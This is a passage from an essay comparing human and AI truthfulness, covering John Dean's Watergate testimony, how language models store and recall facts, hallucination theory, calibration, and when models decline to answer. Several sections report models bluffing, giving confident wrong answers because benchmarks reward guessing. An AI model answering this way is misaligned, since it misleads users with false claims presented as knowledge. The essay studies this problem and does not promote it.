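However, the comparison only partly supports the case for text-only models. A blind woman can feel the banana, smell it and hear the person who tells her that it is yellow. She lacks one sense, whereas a text-only model has none, unless we count its access to text. Her case shows that someone can be truthful about a subject without the sense that reveals it, but not that they could be truthful if they had never had any senses.

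The other reply is that engineers can connect models to cameras and tools, which differ in how much contact with the world they provide. A search result is usually further testimony, though it may be more recent than the training text. Running a program is closer to an experiment, because the computer returns what the program actually produces, even if the model predicted something else. With a live camera at the station, a model could read the departure board much as Anna would, by interpreting light from the board as it currently is, and either of them might misread a digit. The network alone lacks a component that people have, so the difference is radical in the modest sense. Once the system has the camera and uses it, the system and a person differ at this step only in how well they see and how freely they can look again.

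## Recalling facts: human memory and model weights

A witness who saw and heard everything correctly may still report it wrongly a few months later. It is usually hard to tell how wrong the report is, because nobody kept a record to check it against. President Richard Nixon's White House is a famous exception, because he secretly recorded the conversations in his office.

### John Dean and the tapes

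In June 1972, police arrested five men in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. The men had planned to tap the telephones to help President Nixon win re-election. White House officials tried to conceal their part in the operation, and John Dean, the President's counsel, had the job of keeping the investigation away from them. A year later, Dean described the cover-up to a Senate committee in a 245-page opening statement. It covered dozens of meetings in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". Soon afterwards, the committee learned that Nixon had been taping his conversations.

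In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony with the White House transcripts as if the affair had been a psychology experiment. He concentrated on two conversations whose transcripts appeared to be unedited. In the first, on 15 September 1972, Nixon called Dean to his office, where Robert Haldeman, the chief of staff, was also present. A grand jury had just charged the five burglars and two minor figures, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, but nobody more senior, so the cover-up seemed to have worked.

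| Dean's testimony, nine months later | The transcript |
|---|---|
| Nixon asked him to sit down | No such words, though Nixon may have made a gesture |
| Nixon began by saying that Haldeman had kept him posted and that Dean had done a good job | Nixon began with "You had quite a day today, didn't you?" and praised Dean only later |
| Dean replied that he couldn't take the credit | Dean said nothing of the kind |
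| Dean warned that the cover-up might unravel | Dean predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise" |
| Nixon said that J. Edgar Hoover, the former head of the FBI, had told him about the bugging of his 1968 campaign | Nixon did mention the bugging, but it was Dean who brought up Hoover |

Neisser writes that "hardly a word of Dean's account" of how the meeting opened "is true". Dean didn't remember the gist either, and a scorer who counted matching ideas would have given him close to zero. Yet he was right about the cover-up, and the real conversation was as damaging to Nixon as the one Dean made up. In the transcript, Dean and Haldeman discuss the cover-up freely in front of Nixon, who never seems surprised and eventually compliments Dean on "putting your fingers in the leaks".

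Neisser traces a few of the errors to habit, since hosts usually ask visitors to sit down. He thinks most came from Dean's vanity. Dean had wanted praise, and by the following summer he also wished he had given a warning, so he remembered the meeting as it should have been.

Dean did better with the second conversation, on 21 March 1973, when he told Nixon that there was a cancer close to the presidency. He spent the first hour delivering a prepared report, and he later recalled its gist well, but he forgot almost everything said after Haldeman came in. During this meeting Nixon said several times that he could raise a million dollars to pay off the burglars, who were demanding money. Dean remembered the offer but misdated it to 13 March. He told the senators that he could "very vividly recall" how Nixon rolled back his chair and leaned over to Haldeman as he said it, but the transcript for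 13 March contains no such remark.

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory (particular events in one's life) from semantic memory (general knowledge). Neisser thought that Dean's recollections fitted neither, and coined the word "repisodic" for them. A repisodic memory seems to be of a single event but represents what a series of events had in common. Dean had learned from many meetings that Nixon wanted the cover-up to succeed. When the senators asked him about one meeting, he described a scene that expressed this but had never taken place.

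### In what sense Dean was truthful

Dean evidently believed his main claim, that Nixon knew about the cover-up, and it was true. It also depended on the facts. If Nixon had known nothing, their many meetings would have gone differently and Dean would presumably have told a different story. He got this right because he had been at the meetings, whereas a novelist could have written an equally accurate scene by luck.

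Dean's claims about who said what were mostly false. Neisser nevertheless thinks Dean was trying to be honest, and his best evidence is the cross-examination by Senator Howard Baker. Baker asked whether Nixon had actually said that nobody in the White House had been charged. Dean first talked around the question, but when Baker repeated it, he admitted, "I can't recall it," when a liar could have said yes.

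But Baker kept pressing for exact words, and Dean eventually said that Nixon had appreciated how difficult the job had been. Dean agreed that this was "close to the exact language", but it wasn't. Neisser suggests that Dean may have feared for his credibility if he couldn't quote Nixon at all, or may by then have believed his own version. If he was afraid, he did much the same as Carla, who presented a guess about the last train as knowledge. Neisser also suspects that Dean may have deliberately misrepresented his optimistic predictions.

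Dean was sincere about what the senators most needed to know, but perhaps less sincere about how well he remembered it. Kant thought that speakers are directly aware of whether they believe what they say. Dean may have had that awareness, but it wouldn't have helped him much, because he had already come to remember events as he wished they had happened.

Dean was one ambitious man testifying under oath, and Neisser guesses that he reconstructed more than most people do. Geoffrey Hinton's use of Dean as a model of human memory should therefore come with a warning that Dean may be an extreme case.

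### What people keep of a conversation

Psychologists have since recorded ordinary conversations and asked the participants to recall them. They divide the conversation into ideas, the smallest units that carry information, and count how many each person recalls. People usually recall a fifth or less. In 1984, Stafford and Daly tested 128 people five minutes after a seven-minute chat. They recalled 10% of the ideas on average, with individual scores ranging from 0% to 40%. In 1979, Ross and Sicoly waited three or four days and found that people recalled 6% of their own statements and 3% of the other person's.

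A witness who recalls little may still be reliable. Listeners need output-bound accuracy, the share of what a speaker chooses to report that is correct. Someone who recalls only ten ideas out of a hundred but gets nine of them right has an output-bound accuracy of 90%. This accuracy doesn't seem to fall much with time, apparently because people stop mentioning details they are no longer sure of.

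Error estimates for conversation vary widely. Miller, deWinstanley and Carey found an error rate of 7% in 1996. In Ross and Sicoly's study, 56% of the statements that people attributed to their partner were accurate. The most common errors involved things participants had read before the conversation and inferences they had drawn but nobody had voiced. In both cases, the idea had a real source, but participants misremembered what it was.

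A question can also plant a false detail in memory. In 1975, Elizabeth Loftus showed 150 students a short film of a car accident and asked them how fast a white sports car had been going along a country road. For half of them she added the words "when it passed the barn", although the film showed no barn. A week later, 17% of the students who had heard about the barn said they had seen one, compared with less than 3% of the others. They had apparently taken a detail from the question and attributed it to the film. Most students who had heard about the barn did not report seeing one, so the experiment shows that a question can cause this error, not that it usually does.

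### How a model holds a fact

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each list separately.

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of". Recall takes roughly three steps:

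1. At the name of the bridge, the MLPs in the earlier layers add attributes that the training text connected with it, such as its colour and its location.
2. Information about the bridge, and about what the sentence asks for, moves to the last token, "of".
3. Later layers pick out the attribute that fits, which makes "San Francisco" the most probable continuation.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) tested the last step by blocking the final token from attending to the subject, and the model then extracted the attribute far less often. The location of the facts is less settled. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the main role to the MLPs, but *Dissecting Recall* found that the attention components often hold connections between subjects and attributes too. According to *How Do Multilingual Language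 Models Remember Facts?* (2024), the roles of the MLPs and attention also vary between models.

Researchers can even replace a fact by editing a model's weights. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes how one group used this method to change what a model says about a subject, and later did so for 10,000 facts. This is strong evidence that the weights hold the information. Loftus could also change what some of her students reported, but only by talking to them.

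This fits Hinton's view that models rebuild their answers. But *Summing Up the Facts* describes a model's stored facts as one-way tables, meaning that training it on "A is B" does little to teach it that "B is A".

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* whether models get facts wrong because they never stored them or because they can't retrieve them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, testing each fact in several ways. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply it after reading the passage that precedes it in Wikipedia. It counted as knowing the fact only if it also answered four questions about it, two of them in reverse. One of the facts is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to name Oasis when asked which band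 played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

The best models had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. When the models could reason first, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. The models also did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they only had to choose the answer from a list.

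The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because one success counted as storage while a single failure out of four ruled out knowledge. Many people would fail such a test on facts they would say they know. Still, human memory shows a similar pattern. People who can recall only a tenth of a conversation can often tell its exact wording from a paraphrase when shown both.

### Facts that appear only once

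When a model's weights don't contain a fact, the model may guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

They explain such errors with a statistical result about arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. The result applies to base models, which have not yet had the further training that makes them assistants. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, gives the example of pet photographs. A program can learn to sort them into cats and dogs, but no program, however capable, could work out a pet's birthday from its photograph.

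Suppose 80 of 100 birthday notices are about celebrities who appear repeatedly, and the other 20 are about people who appear only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses that 20% share to estimate the chance that the next notice will be about somebody new. If many people have appeared just once, there are probably many more who haven't appeared yet.

A base model learns to produce text with the same statistics as its training text. If a fifth of new birthday notices concern unfamiliar people, a model that imitates them faithfully will also give birthdays for unfamiliar people about a fifth of the time. But it has no information about those dates, so it will be wrong in 364 cases out of 365. Nearly 20% of its birthday notices will therefore be false, even if every notice in the training text was correct. The facts that appear once in the training text are used only to estimate this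 error rate, and most of the predicted errors concern people who never appeared there.

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this that covers questions and answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, meaning the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those in the training text. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and there are 100 million examples, the model must err at least 18% of the time, less δ. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to just under 8% because the third term is larger, but this doesn't mean that a model with less data makes fewer mistakes.

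Kalai and colleagues stress that the result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it imitates the training text poorly, so δ is large. Further training can move an assistant toward this behavior, and they blame the guesses that remain mainly on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

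Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to control. They trained a very simple model, which predicts each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also fine-tuned some older language models on invented biographies. In one of these models, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times towards the end of training cut false statements by about 40% but worsened calibration. The same method made things worse in two other models, so it is not reliable, but the reduction in the first model supports the idea that a model's rate of false statements can fall below the bound if the model becomes less calibrated.

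*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which proved the first version of the theorem, points out that the result does not explain errors about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books. Failures of recall like those Calderon and colleagues measured may account for some of these errors.

The proof also applies to any procedure that learns from examples, including human learning. A person who had read the same notices would know no more about the missing birthdays than the model does. Unlike the model, though, nobody trains people to issue birthday notices at the same rate as a newspaper, and embarrassment would soon stop someone who kept inventing birthdays.

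### How the errors compare

Repetition helps both people and models recall facts. Dean remembered the million dollars, which Nixon kept mentioning, but forgot the compliment about the leaks, even though he had been waiting for that praise. Calderon and colleagues found that the best models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but were much worse at recalling them, often by more than 25 percentage points.

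People and models also confuse similar names. *Autobiographical Misremembering* (Belli, Schuman and Jackson, 1997) reports a survey that asked about 1,500 American adults who John Dean was. About a third were right, 57% said they didn't know, and 10% gave a wrong answer, some confusing him with the actor James Dean or the singer Jimmy Dean. Others in the same research remembered who was involved but mixed up the roles, recalling Joe McCarthy, the senator who accused people of being communists, as a senator accused of being one. Models also have trouble with the direction of a fact, as the Oasis example shows, but a model may get the roles right and still fail to produce the name.

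Whether the gist survives depends on the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. All three answers were wrong, but each would have suited a machine learning researcher like him. They kept a sort of gist, about as good as Dean's belief that Nixon must have asked him to sit down. Dean's account of Nixon's attitude was better, because it captured something particular to Nixon. A birthday has no gist for a wrong answer to preserve. A person who had forgotten the date might still remember that it was in the autumn, or might remember nothing.

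Dean and the models differ most in self-serving distortion. His errors enlarged his own part in events, and Neisser considered him right about the White House except where his own importance was at stake. A listener who knew this could discount his testimony accordingly. The models' false birthdays and dissertation titles don't make anyone look better, so a more useful guide to a model's reliability is how often people have written about the subject. The errors have different causes, and the difference is partly in the model's favour, but it doesn't mean that the accuracy of people and models must be measured on different scales.

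Invented detail is harder to compare. Dean's rolling chair and the made-up dissertation titles are equally specific, and in both cases the detail makes the statement more convincing than it should be. But going beyond the record isn't always a fault. Dean's inference about what Nixon wanted went beyond any single remark, and it was correct. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models trained on materials science and gene regulation, more facts seen only once led to more correct predictions of things absent from the training data. The paper's theory implies that discoveries and hallucinations occur together. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the expected ratio is one discovery for every hallucination.

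### Losing the source

People often remember what they heard but forget who said it. Someone may recall the claim that mobile phones cause cancer but not whether it came from a medical institute or a stranger in a bar. They may then guess the source. In experiments, people who have forgotten who made a remark about the law tend to attribute it to a lawyer rather than a doctor.

A model can guess in the same way. It can also often name the source of a well-known claim correctly, because writers tend to mention the two together, but the name is another fact it learned from text. Training adjusts the same weights for every document and keeps no record of which document caused which change. People and models can therefore both be scored on naming sources, but a model working from its weights has no memory of the occasion when it learned something. People sometimes do, and by Adler's definition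 that is a difference of kind.

Remembering when one learned a fact matters less to truthfulness than one might expect. Hardly anyone can say when they learned that Paris is the capital of France, and they are no less truthful when they say that it is. People remember no more than a model does about learning most of what they know about the world. If truthfulness required that memory, people could be truthful about little beyond their own recent lives.

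A model has no memory of the occasion when it learned something, and this matters when a statement is about that occasion. Senator Baker wanted direct evidence of what Nixon knew, which meant what Dean had heard Nixon say in that room. People can answer such questions, though Dean shows how badly they can do it. If a model without search says that it remembers reading something in a particular newspaper, the newspaper may well have printed it, but the memory of reading it is made up.

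Engineers can supply part of what is missing by building products that save their conversations or keep the web pages they consult. Such a product can show exactly where a statement came from, which makes it more like Nixon's tape recorder than like Dean. The difference is therefore radical only in the modest sense, at least for whatever the product records.

Remembering where you learned a fact also helps you check it. Anna can recall the poster on which she read the train time and wonder whether it was out of date. This check is unreliable, since the students in Loftus's study who reported seeing a nonexistent barn presumably felt that they remembered it. A model that answers from its weights can't check a fact this way, so it needs another way to tell a birthday it has learned from one it is making up.

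## Knowing when to say "I don't know"

Someone who can't remember a friend's birthday usually knows they can't. They may say "some time in the autumn" or admit they have no idea, and either reply is truthful. Carla knew as little about the last train as many honest travellers do, but she went wrong by answering anyway.

### Answers that people keep to themselves

*Memory as Something That Can Be Counted* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes how people decide whether to report what they remember. When an answer comes to mind, the person judges how likely it is to be right (monitoring), then gives it only if that likelihood meets a threshold (control). The threshold depends on how much the person values accuracy over saying more, so a witness in court should set it higher than a guest at a pub quiz.

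This requires scoring people in two ways. Suppose someone faces 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 60 right. Their completeness, the share of all questions they got right, is 60%. Their output-bound accuracy, which ignores the questions they skipped, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. If they had to answer every question, the two scores would always be equal.

In one experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith asked people 60 general-knowledge questions with one-word answers. Some participants came up with the answers themselves, while others chose from a list. In each group, some had to answer every question and others could skip questions. Everyone gained a reward for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one.

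Without a list, people who had to answer every question got 47.6% right. Those who could skip questions got almost the same share of all the questions right, 47.8%, but 76.6% of the answers they gave were correct. They each gave roughly 37 answers, 29 of them right. The people who couldn't skip also got about 29 right, but they got another 31 wrong. Being allowed to skip removed most of the errors without reducing the number of correct answers.

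When participants chose answers from a list, being able to skip questions raised output-bound accuracy from 67.0% to 76.9%, but completeness fell from 67.0% to 61.5%, presumably because a guess from a list is sometimes right. In a later experiment, participants lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer. Output-bound accuracy rose above 90%, and a quarter of the participants made no mistakes, but the group as a whole gave about 25% fewer correct answers.

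People also acted on their confidence very consistently. Koriat and Goldsmith measured this with a correlation that would be 1 if nobody ever withheld an answer they trusted more than one they gave. It averaged 0.97 without a list and 0.93 with one.

Withholding answers improves people's accuracy only if they can judge which of their answers are likely to be right. If their confidence were unrelated to whether they were right, requiring more confidence before answering would remove correct and incorrect answers in the same proportion, so they would answer fewer questions without becoming more accurate.

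Psychologists were slow to study any of this. In *Toward a Psychology of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat, Goldsmith and Pansky (2000) explain that researchers had long treated memory as a storehouse and counted how many items from a list people could recall. False additions hardly mattered under that scoring, so someone who recalled every item could get full marks even if they also gave many wrong ones.

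### What a mistake should cost

Engineers mostly test language models in a similar way, with one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this rewards guessing. A model that doesn't know a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so on average it scores slightly more by guessing than by admitting ignorance. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know, and developers use such scores to decide which models and methods to keep.

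In a review of ten popular tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses other models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and its instructions could lead them to score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

Their remedy is to penalise mistakes and to tell the test-taker the penalty in advance. The examiner picks a number t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the test-taker's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

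p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, turns that condition into

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

or p − pt > t − pt. The term −pt appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p > t. The best policy is therefore to answer only when one's confidence exceeds t.

If t is 0.75, a mistake loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, which must be a slip.) Someone who is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so they should answer. If they are only 70% sure, they can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so they should not. At exactly 75% it makes no difference. If t is 0, there is no penalty for mistakes and any guess is worth making, which is how most tests of models work now.

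This is Koriat and Goldsmith's threshold, set by the penalty for a wrong answer. Their equal rewards and penalties correspond to a t of 0.5. When they made the penalty ten times the reward, which corresponds to a t of 10/11, or about 0.91, people became choosier about what they answered.

The rule doesn't determine how confident a test-taker should be. Someone who is 95% sure of every answer will answer every question as long as the penalty for a mistake is less than 19 points, even if most of the answers are wrong.

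### Two models that know about the same amount

In the Nature version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two small OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. Without being told how answers would be marked, o4-mini declined to answer only 2.6% of the time, while the newer GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the time. When then told to make their best guess, both models answered nearly everything.

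This is close to Koriat and Goldsmith's comparison of people who could skip questions with people who couldn't. The last column below is calculated from the reported shares for the models.

| | Right when answering (nearly) everything | Right when free to skip, of all questions | Right when free to skip, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no list | 47.6% | 47.8% | 76.6% |
| People, choosing from a list | 67.0% | 61.5% | 76.9% |
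| GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 16.0% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 20.2% | 20.6% | 21% |

Each row shows how accuracy changed when skipping was allowed. GPT-5-mini's output-bound accuracy roughly doubled, while o4-mini's hardly changed because it skipped almost nothing. Comparing the people's rows with the models' doesn't show who knows more, because they answered different questions. The people also knew they would be penalized for mistakes, and the models had no such warning.

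When GPT-5-mini could decline to answer, its output-bound accuracy, the share of the answers it gave that were right, was 43%. If it had declined at random, that figure would have been about 22%, the same as when it was told to guess. Telling it to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions, but only about 9% of them (fewer than six) were right. The model was therefore separating questions it could answer from questions it couldn't, though much less sharply than the people did.

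On the usual scoring, o4-mini does better, with 20.6% against 16.0%, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. This supports the claim that ordinary tests reward guessing, but it is weaker evidence that the tests cause models to guess. OpenAI made both models, and they faced much the same public tests, yet it released one that usually holds back from answering. Developers can evidently resist the incentive. They also face other pressures. Dan Klein told Axios that they optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth.

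Three of the four researchers behind the Nature paper work or worked for OpenAI, and a company that makes models may benefit from blaming the exam, but the paper's algebra is correct.

### How well confidence tracks the truth

Monitoring can be good or bad in two ways, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls calibration and sensitivity. People are well calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. They are sensitive if they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but not sensitive, because the forecast is the same on wet and dry days. A speaker needs sensitivity to choose which answers to withhold, and also needs calibration to set the right confidence threshold for withholding them.

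(This is not the calibration in the theorem about birthdays, which concerned how closely a model's probabilities match its training text.)

People often misjudge how likely they are to be right. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and then how sure they were of their answers. Answers they called certain were wrong about a fifth of the time or more, and many participants were willing to bet money on their confidence estimates. Later research found that people are most overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on easy ones.

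Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, concluded that a witness who confidently picks someone out of a properly run line-up at the first attempt is usually right. By the trial, the witness's confidence is much less informative. People's memory of how sure they were is also open to suggestion. In a 1998 experiment by Wells and Bradfield, people watched a video of a crime and then picked the wrong man from a set of photographs that didn't include the culprit. If the experimenter told them that they had identified the suspect, they later remembered having been more certain when they made their choice.

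For models, the results depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence. They can ask the model for a number or look at the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, and *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that these measure different things. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models gave well-calibrated scores on various kinds of multiple-choice questions. But when models state their confidence in words or numbers, they are mostly overconfident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, most models in mid-2025 had a calibration error above 70%. Calibration error is roughly the gap between how sure the models said they were and how often they were right.

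A low calibration error isn't enough for truthfulness either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only false answers, attach a confidence of 0% to each, and be perfectly calibrated. The model would be honest in a sense, but users who ignored its stated confidence would still form false beliefs.

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks, including predicting American football games and Oscar winners, answering trivia questions and guessing what a sketch showed. Both groups were overconfident, and their calibration and sensitivity were similar, with the chatbots slightly ahead on both. The clearest difference was that people who did worse than they had expected generally lowered their estimates afterwards, but chatbots often didn't. One version of Google's Gemini recognised fewer than one of the 20 sketches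 on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14.

The chatbots in that research are now old, and people who misread a sketch can often tell from the struggle that they did badly. But if the finding holds for newer models, there is a real gap between them and people, because people learn from their own track record which subjects to keep quiet about.

### What a model's confidence is about

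Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) describes an experiment with ten models whose weights are public. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model estimated how likely it was to get it right. At first the estimates had essentially no correlation with whether the model answered correctly. After the researchers trained the models to predict their own accuracy, the estimates improved in all ten models and on all five sets of questions.

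However, the improvement came from two different signals. On questions similar to those used in training, the new estimates tracked whether the model would be right, but on less familiar questions they tracked how consistently it would give the same answer. Consistency is a useful clue because invented answers tend to vary, like the three birthdays a model gave for Kalai. But a consistent answer can still be wrong, as when someone has always believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

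*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared 20 leading models on six tests to see whether the models that were more confident about a question also did better on it. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said they couldn't answer it. Once the researchers removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the link between confidence and performance collapsed.

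If an opera lover and a football fan took the same quiz, and both were confident about the football questions and doubtful about the opera ones, we would suspect that the opera lover was judging the questions rather than her own knowledge. The models seem to do something like this. It works fairly well for them, probably because they learn from much the same text and so find much the same facts hard. But it won't help a model notice a gap in its knowledge that other models don't share. The study gives no comparable figure for people, who also rely to some extent on whether a question sounds hard.

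The researchers noticed that mathematics had looked like an exception because some models were trying to solve the problems before stating their confidence. The paper treats this as a flaw in the measurement because it bypasses the self-knowledge being studied. But it doesn't make the models any less truthful. A person asked whether they can do a sum may also try it first, which is a better way to find out than relying on a feeling.

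### Recognising a name

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have found part of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers or declines. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) identifies patterns of internal activity in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't, across films, cities, songs and athletes. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made a model refuse questions it could otherwise answer, while strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent details about things that didn't exist.

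These interventions show that the patterns influence the answer rather than just accompany it. Ferrando and colleagues found the patterns in the base model, before it was trained as an assistant, yet the same patterns controlled refusals in the assistant. Apparently the network learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones while learning to predict text, and later training taught it to use that distinction when deciding whether to decline.

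*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces a similar circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of internal features pushes the model towards answering that it doesn't know. Other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress that default. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features become active and the model answers basketball. If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the default stays on and the model answers that it doesn't know. When the researchers switched on the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

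The circuit can also misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Recognising his name had switched off its default of declining to answer, even though it had too little information about his papers to answer correctly.

The false claim that Gary Marcus has a pet chicken called Henrietta could have arisen in the same way. Marcus is fairly well known, and a model that recognises his name may answer questions about his private life. Nobody has traced the error, so this is only a guess.

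Familiarity also misleads people. In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of names that weren't famous. A day later, they were more likely to mistake those names for famous ones, because the names seemed familiar and they no longer remembered why. Koriat and colleagues describe several such clues that people use to decide whether to trust a memory, including how vivid and detailed it is.

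People can therefore draw on more cues than the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seems to respond largely to whether a name is familiar. This matters for truthfulness because it affects how well a speaker can tell whether they know the answer, but the circuit still works well enough to flag Michael Batkin as an unfamiliar name.

### How often leading models decline

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four of the strongest models then available on the SimpleQA questions. The shares below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding. The last column shows the results after a simple check in which the model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the answer became "I don't know".

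| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, of answers given | Right, of answers given, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% | 63% |

Three of the four models hardly ever declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the time, but its output-bound accuracy was only slightly higher than GPT-5's or Grok 4's. Declining often therefore doesn't necessarily mean declining on the right questions, although part of the difference may be that Claude could answer fewer of the questions correctly in the first place.

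The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers. It gave the models no new facts and used no outside judge, so the evidence that an answer was unreliable must already have been available in the answers each model would give if asked again. The models didn't use that evidence when they answered only once. The check also removed some correct answers, from three per 100 questions for Claude to 13 for Grok, so ordinary scoring would rate the models lower with the check than without it.

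Kalai and colleagues also told the models how they would score the answers. In almost every case, the models declined to answer more often as the penalty for mistakes rose, much as people do. With one point off for each mistake, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 per question and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with three or nine points off, all four models were still so overconfident that they scored below zero, and would have done better to say "I don't know" to every question.

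A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had a similar tendency when it came out in April 2026. The website Live in the Future reports that it set a record on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, with 57% of its answers correct and a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate is the share of the questions it didn't get right where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined about 6%.

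GPT-5.5 probably knows more than its rivals, and it also bluffs. Live in the Future concludes that the top scorers are the models most willing to bluff, not the ones that know the most. The claim about knowledge is hard to believe, because GPT-5-mini gained fewer than six percentage points by guessing at almost everything, and no amount of bluffing would have taken it to 57%.

### Whether models lack the step or do it badly

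Evidence suggests that some models can notice uncertainty and withhold judgement, though Quattrociocchi and colleagues claimed that models can do neither. GPT-5-mini withheld most of its answers, and those it gave were much more often right. In other models, researchers have found internal activity that distinguishes known from unknown names, and changing that activity changed whether a model answered.

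People and models can therefore be placed on one scale at this step, for example by how much more accurate the answers they give become when they may skip questions. Training moves models along this scale without adding a new component, as it did with the ten models that learned to predict their own accuracy. Recognizing when to decline doesn't require knowing more. Kalai and colleagues remark that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily tell that it should decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough. The same is true of people.

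The remaining difference is considerable, but it is one of degree. In deciding whether to answer, models put too much weight on whether a name or a question looks familiar, and most of the leading ones have such a low threshold that they answer nearly everything. Their failure to learn from a run of mistakes is the best candidate for a difference of kind, but the evidence for it comes from a few older chatbots, and a product that kept a record of the model's past errors might correct it.

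A good threshold also depends on how much a mistake would matter to the listener. A wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry, but users rarely state the stakes, as Kalai and colleagues concede. Anna can see that the stranger at the station has a suitcase and nowhere to stay, and she may check the timetable for that reason alone. A model has to infer the stakes from what the user types. It may do so well or badly, but the models that adjusted to a stated penalty could at least respond to the stakes when they were given.

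## Explaining one's own reasons

A stranger who doubts what Anna says about the last train can check the timetable. If he asks why she prefers the train to the bus, he has nothing to check, and most people would take her word for it. People seem to have more authority about their own reasons than about anything else, so such explanations are a promising place to look for a difference in kind between human and AI truthfulness.

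### The stockings on the right

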